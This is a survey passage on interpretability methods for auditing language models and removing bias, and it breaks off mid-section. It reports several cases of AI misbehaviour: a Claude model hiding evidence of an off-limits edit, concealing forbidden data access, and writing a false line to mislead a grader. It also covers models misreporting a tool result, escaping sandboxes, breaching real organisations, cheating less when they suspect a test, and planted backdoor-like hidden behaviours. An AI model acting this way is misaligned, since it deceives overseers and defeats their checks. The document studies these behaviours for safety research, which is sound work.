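| Writing the user's message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent's own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
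| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. They worked because a second language model wrote a large and varied set of prompts. The text completion tool required the agent to write its own prompts, and the agent never used it in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had been trained on documents and then trained to imitate evasive answers. On models trained with KTO, agents did slightly worse with white-box tools than without them. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model. On the hardest models, which had been trained on example conversations and then with KTO, no tool, black-box or white-box, improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

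SAEs helped in one case. One of the easier models was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this in one of 16 runs. With an SAE, it noticed features for AI governance and regulation, asked about them, and succeeded in eight runs. However, it succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

Part of the problem was that the agent made poor use of what the SAE showed. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The SAE gave the agent a useful clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on to ask generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and think it may narrow as agents improve. A human expert might also have made more of the clue. For now,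 an organisation that buys an SAE-based audit is relying on the auditor's judgement at least as much as on the SAE.

The benchmark measures how often an audit finds a real problem but not how often it raises a false alarm, since every model had a planted behaviour and the agent could be wrong nine times out of ten and still succeed. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that included harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two benign ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, and two benign models are too few to estimate a rate of false alarms.

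### Models that keep secrets

Black-box methods also did better in a set of smaller tests in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. The first gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never said it. The second followed an encoded instruction, such as to reply in Polish, without revealing the instruction. The third answered personal questions as if it knew the user's gender. A smaller language model then had to guess the secret from an answer and the output of one technique.

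When the prompts asked for the secret directly, prefilling and having the model write the user's message had success rates of over 90% for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. SAEs and the logit lens also helped, but less. The secret word was hard to find with every technique, though prefilling worked better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language.

The white-box tools did detect information about the secret. When Cywiński and colleagues took the same readings from the original model, which had no secret, the readings mostly did not help the auditor and were sometimes misleading. But a model can refuse to answer "What is your secret?" without using the secret, and then its activations may not contain it. Lists of tokens were more useful than descriptions of SAE features, which tended to be too broad to identify a single word.

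Black-box methods have not been enough for every hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues in which investigators with only black-box access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. The black-box methods that work best can also require writing part of the model's answer or having the model write the user's side of the conversation, which few products let customers do.

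### Comparing a model before and after training

Developers often have a copy of the model from before the training that may have caused the problem, which these auditors did not have. Developers can run the same prompts through the earlier and later versions and see which features have become more active. Researchers call this model diffing.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, used concept decomposition to study emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had given that name to their finding that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also became malicious in unrelated conversations. Fine-tuning on bad advice has the same effect. The OpenAI researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice. When a user said they needed money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank and starting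 a Ponzi scheme.

The researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from text like GPT-4o's pretraining data. For each feature, they calculated the average activation on a set of test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by the increase. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 to see which made it misbehave. This left ten features that could produce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned ones. They worked out what the features meant only after this selection, by looking at the texts that activated them most.

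The strongest feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Several others were about sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. This suggests that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its early training texts, including bad ones, and that fine-tuning on bad car advice strengthens a bad character because playing one makes such advice more likely. The model would then also show the character's other behaviour.

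The change in the toxic persona feature separated all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones. It also gave an early warning, because the feature was already clearly more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad and the model still scored 0% on the test for misalignment. Misbehaviour appeared in that test only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

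A developer could use this signal to check a dataset before scaling up training. It is weaker evidence of a hidden fault in the model trained on 5% bad data, because that model may have been harmless. The feature also became more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. This case is closer to a real detection, because the model scored 0% on the same test but proved more deceptive on others.

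This was still an easy audit, as the OpenAI researchers acknowledge. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, could reproduce it at will, and had prompts that brought it out. The fine-tuning was short and narrow, so few other things had changed. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the test prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. But they could not do the steering step without knowing which behaviour to measure. They also say that SAEs helped them make progress faster than simpler methods did, but they base this on their experience and did not measure the difference.

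Fine-tuning also changes features that have nothing to do with misbehaviour. Suppose that after training on bad car advice, a feature for car engines rises from 0.1 to 2.0 and a feature for villains rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The engine feature ranks higher, but it would probably also rise to 2.0 after training on good car advice. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) therefore compares the misaligned model with one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field. In this example, the engine feature would no longer rank highly if it were 2.0 in both models.

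Other researchers have reached similar results without SAEs. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work in which separately trained misaligned models converged on nearly the same direction in their activations. The paper itself extracts the persona before any misaligned model exists and compares interventions on it with matched random interventions. These results make the persona explanation more convincing, but they also show that an SAE is not the only way to reach it.

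It is unclear how much model diffing adds to prompting both copies. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study by Minder and colleagues (2025), in which an agent that compared activations was significantly more accurate at inferring the subject of the fine-tuning than agents that could only use prompts. But they also list a 2026 paper by Kempf and colleagues titled *Simple LLM baselines are competitive for model diffing*.

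### Do planted behaviours resemble real ones?

Minder and colleagues' result is also a reason for caution about auditing games. If short, narrow training leaves obvious traces in a model's activations, white-box tools may find a planted behaviour that they would miss if it had developed gradually over long training.

For an early draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and user-gender models on little except the secret. This biased the secret-word model's activations towards the word, so white-box tools looked unrealistically good at finding it. For the final version, the researchers added ten times as many ordinary conversations to the training data.

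Planting a behaviour can also make a tool look worse than it is, if the training damages the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined two published sets of models with planted behaviours and found that many had lost general abilities. One set came from a study of hidden decision rules, such as when to recommend buying a car. Training to answer only "yes" or "no" had damaged some of these models so much that they gave no reason for a decision when asked. In the other set, of 19 models, the logit lens found the planted behaviour more easily in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). These models also differed in other ways, so the damage may not fully explain the correlation. But when the researchers retrained 80 models from the first set with a gentler method, the logit lens results also tended to improve most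 for the models that recovered the most ability.

Their remedies include averaging the doctored model's weights with those of the original, which keeps more of the original's abilities but weakens the planted behaviour. They advise against adding ordinary conversations to the training without checking the effect, because this sometimes damaged the models too. They also built models with medical biases, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, and again found that the model's condition affected whether an agent discovered the bias. A hospital that reads "the tool found the bias in our tests" should therefore ask how the developer made the test models.

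Developers accept much of this criticism. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which way of planting a behaviour best represents future models, so they recommend testing tools on many kinds. Their results support that recommendation, since a benchmark with only the easiest models would have made white-box tools look useful. Cywiński and colleagues expect secrets that arise naturally to be spread more widely through a model and harder to find. Emergent misalignment partly answers the criticism, because the researchers planted bad advice and the wider malice developed by itself.

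Anthropic has also used NLAs to investigate a fault that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as a non-native English speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they later found some in which the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language. This case avoids the problem of artificial traces, but there is no complete list of the model's faults, so it can't show how many others the NLA missed.

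## What have they added to safety assessments of released AI models?

Before releasing a language model, a developer usually tests it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour and publishes the results in a document called a system card. Nobody has planted anything in these models for investigators to find, so they have no known answers to check their findings against. Anthropic has used concept tools in its assessments of several Claude models, mostly to explain odd behaviour and to find out whether a model behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested.

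In 2025, Anthropic suppressed the evaluation-awareness features of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model's behaviour in tests changed. If a model acts differently when it doesn't recognise a test, its good test results may not carry over to real use. But suppressing any features can change a model's behaviour, so a fair experiment also suppresses unrelated features and compares the two effects.

### Tracing odd behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6

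When Opus 4.6 answered English questions in other languages, the investigators could check their explanation because the cause was in the model's training data. In one transcript, the model replied in Russian to an English message that mentioned vodka. The word "vodka" did not seem to be the trigger, because the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian at earlier tokens, and the model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne".

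The researchers then examined five transcripts, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted the languages named in the NLA's descriptions. The descriptions repeatedly named the language of the eventual reply well before the model began writing it. They rarely named other foreign languages, so the NLA was not mentioning languages at random. The model seemed fixed on a language before it had any plausible clue, and this led the researchers to suspect the faulty training examples they later found.

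Those examples are better evidence than a second reading of the activations would be, because anyone with access to the training data can see the fault. Retraining the model without them would show more directly whether they caused the behaviour. The case also comes close to grade four, because the descriptions led the researchers to suspect a particular fault. It does not reach grade three, because a developer who saw a model answer English questions in Russian could have searched the training data for the same mismatch without an NLA.

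A second fault, which was harder to explain, was that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored surprising results from tools in automated tests. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

A developer would want to know whether the model meant to deceive the user. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool and later returned to that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model misreported the result, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it registered the conflict but had not planned to deceive.

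They checked this with an attribution graph, which uses derivatives to estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to an answer. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active across the original problem, and its estimated contribution was larger than that of a feature for numbers ending in 92, which was active on the tool's output. This supports their account of where the number came from. It is weaker evidence about deception, because it does not explain why the model did not mention the conflict.

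### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

In one safety test, Anthropic checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after it learns that he is about to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined and did not mention a test, but the NLA's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To find out how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, used the NLA to describe the activation at each one, and had another language model check the descriptions for signs of evaluation awareness. They counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if at least one description did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model 97% of the time.

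Anthropic reports a rate of 16% in a test of destructive actions during coding, such as deleting important files, although the model never voiced suspicion in that test. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and under 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude's website. Real coding work is a fairer comparison for the coding tests, and the rate there was 4%, or two transcripts out of 50, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. Ten of the study's 16 tests had a rate above 5%, and in seven of those the model never mentioned being tested.

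The figures depend heavily on what counts as awareness. On SWE-bench, the grader counted descriptions such as "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, but a model can recognise the style of a famous benchmark without concluding that someone is testing it.

Small errors also add up when a transcript is counted if just one of its 50 descriptions is flagged. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 100, it would wrongly flag about 40% of transcripts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39). The low rates in real use show that such errors are much rarer than this on ordinary text, but they could be more common on tests, which contain more exam-like wording.

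Nobody can observe what the model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure changed as expected. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to sound more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a message from someone who had just made the compound. The measured rate fell or stayed the same in every test, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In six tests, they also steered the model with a direction for evaluation awareness. Adding the direction raised the rate in all six, and subtracting it lowered the rate.

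The steering result is weaker than it looks because the NLA's input is the activations that the researchers altered. The result shows that the NLA can detect the direction they added, which came from comparing a prompt that announces a test with one that does not. Rewriting the prompts avoids this problem but also removes the exam-like wording that might mislead the grader.

The measured rate can also be too low. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 voiced suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. The 50 tokens were a small sample from responses thousands of tokens long, and even the descriptions of tokens right next to a voiced suspicion did not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the rate to compare tests, not to estimate how often the model believes it is being tested.

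They accept that simpler methods might do the same job, such as a linear probe or asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Asking is easy, but a deceptive model could lie, and a model that rereads the whole conversation may notice clues it missed the first time. A linear probe has neither drawback, so it is the baseline an NLA would have to beat to reach grade three on this task.

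### Cover-ups by Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic also used SAEs during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. *Section 4b*, part of an online summary of the system card, describes an automated system that regularly sampled training transcripts and checked them with SAE features for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly), deception, evaluation awareness and distress.

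The model sometimes hid its misbehaviour. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a case in which it inserted code that gave it permission to edit something off limits, then removed the evidence and called this tidying up. Features for "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active, and the verbaliser described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". In another case, the model came across the answer to a numerical task in a database that it was not supposed to read. It did not disclose this, and gave an estimate with a margin of error that was "tight but not implausibly tight".

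Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add an example from training. The model was told to complete a task without macros, which are named shortcuts for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The NLA described this line as a trick to mislead the grader.

A careful reader of the script could have spotted the macro without special tools. The internal evidence is useful because it can help show why the model wrote the line. An innocent mistake and a deliberate cover-up need different fixes, and a cover-up is much more worrying in a model that works unsupervised.

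However, a "concealment" feature may be active only because the model is processing the topic of concealment, as it presumably would when reading a crime novel. The agreement between the SAE and the NLA is only partly reassuring, because both use the same model's activations. A better check would compare these transcripts with honest clean-ups that use similar wording. If the feature were equally active in both, its activity would be weak evidence about the model's intentions.

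The same caution applies to a case in which the model lacked a tool for deleting files and emptied them instead. Transformer reports that a representation of "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active at the time. Anthropic likewise concludes in the system card for a later model, Mythos 5, that the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive as it takes them. This may mean the model can recognise a forbidden action, which would be useful to know, but it doesn't establish that the model feels guilty.

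According to Transformer, the cover-ups were extremely rare and seem to have occurred only in earlier versions of Mythos Preview. Anthropic was fairly confident that the model was trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. The company withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of a separate risk. As thezvi explains in *Claude Mythos*, the model could have given attackers previously unknown ways into nearly all the world's software.

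### Rising evaluation awareness in newer models

*Evaluation Awareness*, another page of the same online summary, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but saw only modest effects on behaviour.

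In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), their outputs more often expressed suspicion of being tested than those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

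*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a measure, also included in the system card, that is based on the model's internals. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means the internal readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5. These figures are not comparable with the 16% and 26% for Opus 4.6, which required only a sign of awareness, not a link to a choice.

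cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. Another test in the same assessment shows why this matters. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed computer environment, and gave them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. The table sets the results beside the awareness scores from the other transcripts.

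| Model | Awareness linked to a choice | Used credentials or files outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 broke out of the sandbox far less often than Mythos 5.1. A general rise in evaluation awareness does not explain this well, because Opus 5.5 broke out almost as rarely as Mythos 5.2 with an awareness score close to that of Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 may still have recognised this particular sandbox as a test and avoided breaking out for that reason. Anthropic could investigate by rerunning the scenarios with evaluation awareness suppressed, a technique it has already used on Mythos Preview.

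An outside researcher measured an effect on behaviour with a much simpler method. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, with and without a line in the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%.

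The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. They come from a single task, and a model may treat the added line as a hint to behave well, which is different from working out for itself that it is being tested. But the experiment measures a change in behaviour directly, whereas the 43% depends on a judge's view of whether an internal reading influenced a choice.

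Low cheating rates can mislead in other ways. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs across peralice's whole benchmark, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But some of Fable's apparently honest solutions came with false statements about the numbers used in the code.

### The 2026 cybersecurity incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that it had set up incorrectly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Evaluation awareness could be dangerous here for the opposite reason, because a model that mistakes real systems for part of an exercise may attack them without intending real harm. A model that attacks systems it knows are real has a more serious fault, but its actions might look exactly the same.

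Concept tools could in principle help tell these cases apart, but an NLA's tendency to invent details would be a serious problem in such an investigation. According to criticisms by Nathan Calvin that thezvi relays in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked this back.

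In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because disclosures of the incidents had made the company less certain. It cited what models had done during tests, which anyone could have recognised as a problem without looking at activations.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Anthropic also accepts that its ways of measuring this awareness are imperfect. As Kumari explains in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, evaluation awareness can affect tests of dangerous abilities as well as tests of good behaviour. A model might deliberately do badly in a test of dangerous abilities to improve its chances of release, or to reduce the monitoring it faces afterwards.

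The *Risk Report* gives several arguments for a low rating. One is that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely given the results of the alignment assessment, which includes the work on model internals. According to thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic accepted that Mythos 5.2's greater abilities weakened this argument. It kept the rating at "low" because it thought the other arguments were enough. A reassuring result from the work on model internals was therefore not essential to the rating, although an alarming one might have changed it.

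### Too many features to read

An SAE lists active features for every token, so an investigator using one to study even a short transcript can face thousands to millions of feature activations. Many of these concern grammar or word choice. Anthropic has tried to narrow the search, for example by using contrasting prompts to isolate relevant groups of features in Opus 4.6. However, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) still describe the work as unwieldy in *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders*.

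Their solution is to average the activations of all the tokens in a turn (one message from the user or the model) and train an SAE on the averages. If a message has 500 tokens and the SAE keeps 100 features for each activation, the investigator has 50,000 feature activations to consider with an ordinary SAE and 100 with a turn-averaged one.

Der, Kamath and Thompson trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) and a turn-averaged SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open language model. In one conversation, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model answered 95 instead of 88. The most active features in the ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic. The most active feature in the turn-averaged SAE was about wrong answers to number puzzles, which is what an auditor would want to know.

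They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the two on a larger set of messages. Given only the features, it picked the right message out of ten 95% of the time with the ordinary SAE and 74% with the turn-averaged one. Ordinary features often match exact words in a message, which makes the message easy to identify. Asked which features described the message more completely, it chose the turn-averaged ones 77% of the time. Neither measure shows whether an auditor would find more faults.

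Averaging may also hide brief events. When Opus 4.6 misreported the tool's result, the signs of deception appeared only at the token where it gave the wrong report. A feature with a strength of 10 at one token and 0 at the other 499 averages only 0.02, so an auditor could easily miss it. An auditor could use turn-averaged features to choose which messages to examine with an ordinary SAE, but would still overlook a message whose only warning sign lasted one token.

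NLAs produce more readable text, but Anthropic considers them too compute-intensive for large-scale monitoring during training. They are better suited to investigating transcripts that already look suspicious.

### What the developers plan, and who can check their findings

Google DeepMind's interpretability team decided in 2025 to do less basic research on SAEs, after a linear probe did better than SAEs at detecting harmful intent. In May 2026, Anthropic said it would continue to use NLAs in its investigations, add checks for unspoken evaluation awareness to future pre-release audits, and try to make NLAs cheaper and more reliable.

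The difference between known and unknown concepts helps to reconcile these plans. Anthropic's clearest success began with a fault that nobody could explain, the replies in the wrong language. Evaluation awareness, like harmful intent, is a known concept, so Anthropic has less reason to prefer an NLA to a probe for detecting it.

All these cases concern Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic trained the models, built most of the tools and chose which cases to publish. OpenAI's study of the "toxic persona" feature examined models that its researchers had fine-tuned to misbehave, so it was not a pre-release assessment. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release, but testing a model's behavior does not check whether a description of its activations is accurate.

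Outsiders can test the NLA method, since Anthropic has released its code and trained NLAs for several open models. But they cannot repeat the work on Claude without its weights and, for the language case, its training data. Published case studies also tend to be successes, so a regulator judging how much NLAs help in practice would need to know how many investigations began with an NLA description and how many of those produced no finding.

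## Can they find and remove bias and shortcuts?

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in a model's training data but fails elsewhere. The standard example is Waterbirds, an image dataset for training networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most of the waterbirds appear against water and most of the landbirds against land, so a network can do well by looking at the background. The average accuracy of such a network may seem fine, but it will often misclassify waterbirds on land. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and cue where the model does worst.

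A shortcut that involves gender or race can lead to discrimination. It is easier to study than a model's unstated representation that it may be in a test, because researchers can build a test set without the misleading pattern and count the model's errors.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) introduced SHIFT, a method in which a person inspects the SAE features a classifier relies on and removes those that should not affect its predictions. They tested it on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. They trained a linear classifier on activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

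To apply SHIFT, the researchers used derivatives to estimate how much each feature contributed to the classifier's answers, and got a list of 67 features. They looked at the texts that activated each one and judged 55 to be irrelevant. One of the 55 was active on female-related words in biographies of women and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept a feature that was active on "nurse" and "RN". They set the 55 features to zero and, as an optional last step, retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies with those features still at zero.

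The table shows how often the classifier's answer matched each person's profession and how often it matched their gender ("professor" for men, "nurse" for women). A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50% in the gender column.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Removing 55 neurons, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
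| Similarity to 20 keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Removing 55 features, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with retraining performed nearly as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, although the researchers used no balanced data to choose the features. Choosing features by interpreting them worked at least as well as choosing them by their measured effect on gender. The researchers could not try SHIFT with neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. The keyword method, which describes a biography only by its similarity to words such as "hospital" and "tenure", did less well in this experiment. But when the researchers repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, the keyword method had a worst-group accuracy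 of 86.7%, compared with 50.0% for SHIFT before retraining and 92.9% after.

An even simpler method may be enough for this task. In *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, researchers deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and trained an ordinary classifier on the remaining text. Its accuracy was 93.7% overall and 89.2% for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. But the classifier used an earlier layer of Pythia-70M than Marks and colleagues had used. At their layer, deleting the words gave only 86.5%, and someone with only biased data might not have known which layer to pick. The researchers conclude that Bias in Bios is too simple to show whether SHIFT is useful, and that SHIFT may still be a good method.

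Deleting words only works if someone already suspects that gender is the cue. SHIFT should have an advantage when nobody suspects the cue, because a person reading the list of features would come across it. The experiment did not test this, since the researchers had chosen the gender cue and knew what to look for. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, includes an automatic version of SHIFT that depends even more on prior knowledge, because it replaces the human reader with a probe trained to detect the unwanted cue.

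The results also depend on which SAE is used. In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), SHIFT's worst-group accuracy before retraining ranged from 48.6% to 88.5% across different SAEs.

### Finding shortcuts in sets of images

*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) looks for shortcuts in the training data, before any classifier has learned them. It trains an SAE on CLIP's activations for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. For each class, it separates target concepts, which are needed to recognise the class, from context concepts, such as the background. It flags a context concept as a possible bias if it is unusually strong in that class.

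To decide whether a concept is a target, the program hides the part of the picture where the concept appears and checks how well CLIP still matches the picture to the class name. It then does the same with only that part visible. Suppose the match is 0.30 for a whole picture of a sea turtle, 0.20 without the shell and 0.24 for the shell alone. The shell's score is the average of 0.30 / 0.20 and 0.24 / 0.30, which is 1.15. If the match is 0.29 without the sand and 0.18 for the sand alone, the sand scores about 0.82. Concepts that score well above the average for the class count as targets.

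About 75% of ImageNet's pictures of leatherback sea turtles show a beach, and only 15% were taken underwater. The program also found links that nobody had annotated, such as those between mannequins and necklaces and between ice rinks and New York City.

In a test with known shortcuts, Choi and Lim's program had to retrieve ten pictures containing each one. It made no mistakes on Waterbirds or on a set of celebrity faces, but neither did two of the three rival methods. On a harder set, 73–74% of the pictures it retrieved were correct, compared with 60–67% for the best rival. The rivals train a classifier and study its errors, so they can miss a shortcut if the test pictures contain no exceptions to it. Choi and Lim's program avoids this problem by examining the training pictures directly.

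A pattern in the data may not affect a model. Choi and Lim tested for an effect by running 34 existing classifiers on ImageNet's test pictures, grouped by the strength of their target and bias concepts. The classifiers were generally more accurate when both were strong than when the target concepts were strong but the bias concepts were weak. This is consistent with the classifiers relying partly on context, although unusual pictures may also be harder for other reasons.

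A person also needs to check the program's labels. The program uses CLIP to determine which concepts are necessary, so if CLIP relies on beaches to recognise turtles, the program may count "beach" as a target. The threshold for a bias is relative to the other concepts in the class, so the program will usually label some concepts as biases even when the pictures are varied. The average was 2.45 biases per class.

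### Correcting an image classifier

Unlike *ConceptScope*, the method in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) repairs a model. It rewrites CLIP's representation of each picture as a combination of concepts. The researchers used text descriptions to identify the background concepts in Waterbirds, then rebuilt the representations without them. Worst-group accuracy rose by 22.6% and the accuracy gap shrank by 17.8%. If these are percentage points and the gap is the usual one between average and worst-group accuracy, average accuracy also rose by about 5 points, so the correction did not harm performance on ordinary pictures. On a set of wildlife photographs, accuracy tripled but remained low, rising from 6.23% to 18.8%.

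Whitening is a simple alternative for this task too. It rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction, and it doesn't require naming or removing a concept. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), whitening before training a linear probe raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points but made no clear difference on a text task. The two gains are not directly comparable, because the first study used CLIP without training a classifier on the birds.

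Removing a single feature is unlikely to be enough to remove a bias or shortcut. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that suppressing one relevant feature everywhere in an image lowered the classifier's raw score for the correct aircraft by only 0.098 on average. Suppressing random features had almost no effect, so the selected features mattered, but the classifier's evidence was spread over many features and parts of the image.

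### First language and gender in speaking tests

Automatic graders mark speaking tests that can affect immigration and job applications. Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026), in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, examined two research graders, one that uses only a transcript and one that also uses the audio. They learned CAVs for first language, gender and age from the answers of 1,657 candidates in a real business English exam. Human examiners had scored these answers from 0 to 6.

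They then measured the angle between each CAV and the direction that raises the grader's score fastest. Their measure is 1 if the two are perpendicular, which means the concept has no effect on the score. It is below 1 if adding more of the concept raises the score, and above 1 if adding more lowers the score.

In one layer of the audio grader, a classifier recognised gender with 85.0% accuracy and Dutch speakers with 88.5%, when guessing would give 50%. But the sensitivities were close to 1 (1.02 and 0.96), so the grader barely used this information. An auditor who used only a linear probe might have wrongly reported bias. The transcript grader held less information about first language. In its last hidden layer, a classifier recognised Dutch speakers with only 65.6% accuracy, but the sensitivity was 0.52, so moving towards "Dutch" raised the score.

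This is not necessarily bias. The human examiners gave Dutch speakers 0.82 points more than other candidates on average. A classifier can identify some Dutch speakers from their good English alone, so the "Dutch" direction may partly represent English ability. Comparing Dutch speakers with other candidates who had the same human score would help separate bias from ability.

Labroo and colleagues also learned CAVs from the strengths of SAE features and converted them back into directions in the original activations, hoping that these directions would be cleaner. This made the concepts easier to recognise but weakened their measured effect on the score. For Dutch speakers, the sensitivity moved from 0.52 to 0.92, close to no effect. The effect of having at least basic English, which should influence the score, also weakened, from 0.46 to 0.67, so the change for Dutch speakers may not mean that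 the SAE separated first language from ability. Labroo and colleagues conclude that the SAEs did not improve the measurement of bias. An SAE is trained to rebuild activations, with no objective for preserving the directions that matter for the score.

CAVs have passed a test in this field where the correct answer was known. Labroo and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Wei and colleagues deliberately gave a simpler grader a bias about first language and then recovered it with CAVs. Nobody deliberately added a bias to the two newer graders, so the correct values for them are unknown.

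### Race and gender in hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real CVs from IT workers and asked whether to interview each person. They changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and always told the models not to discriminate.

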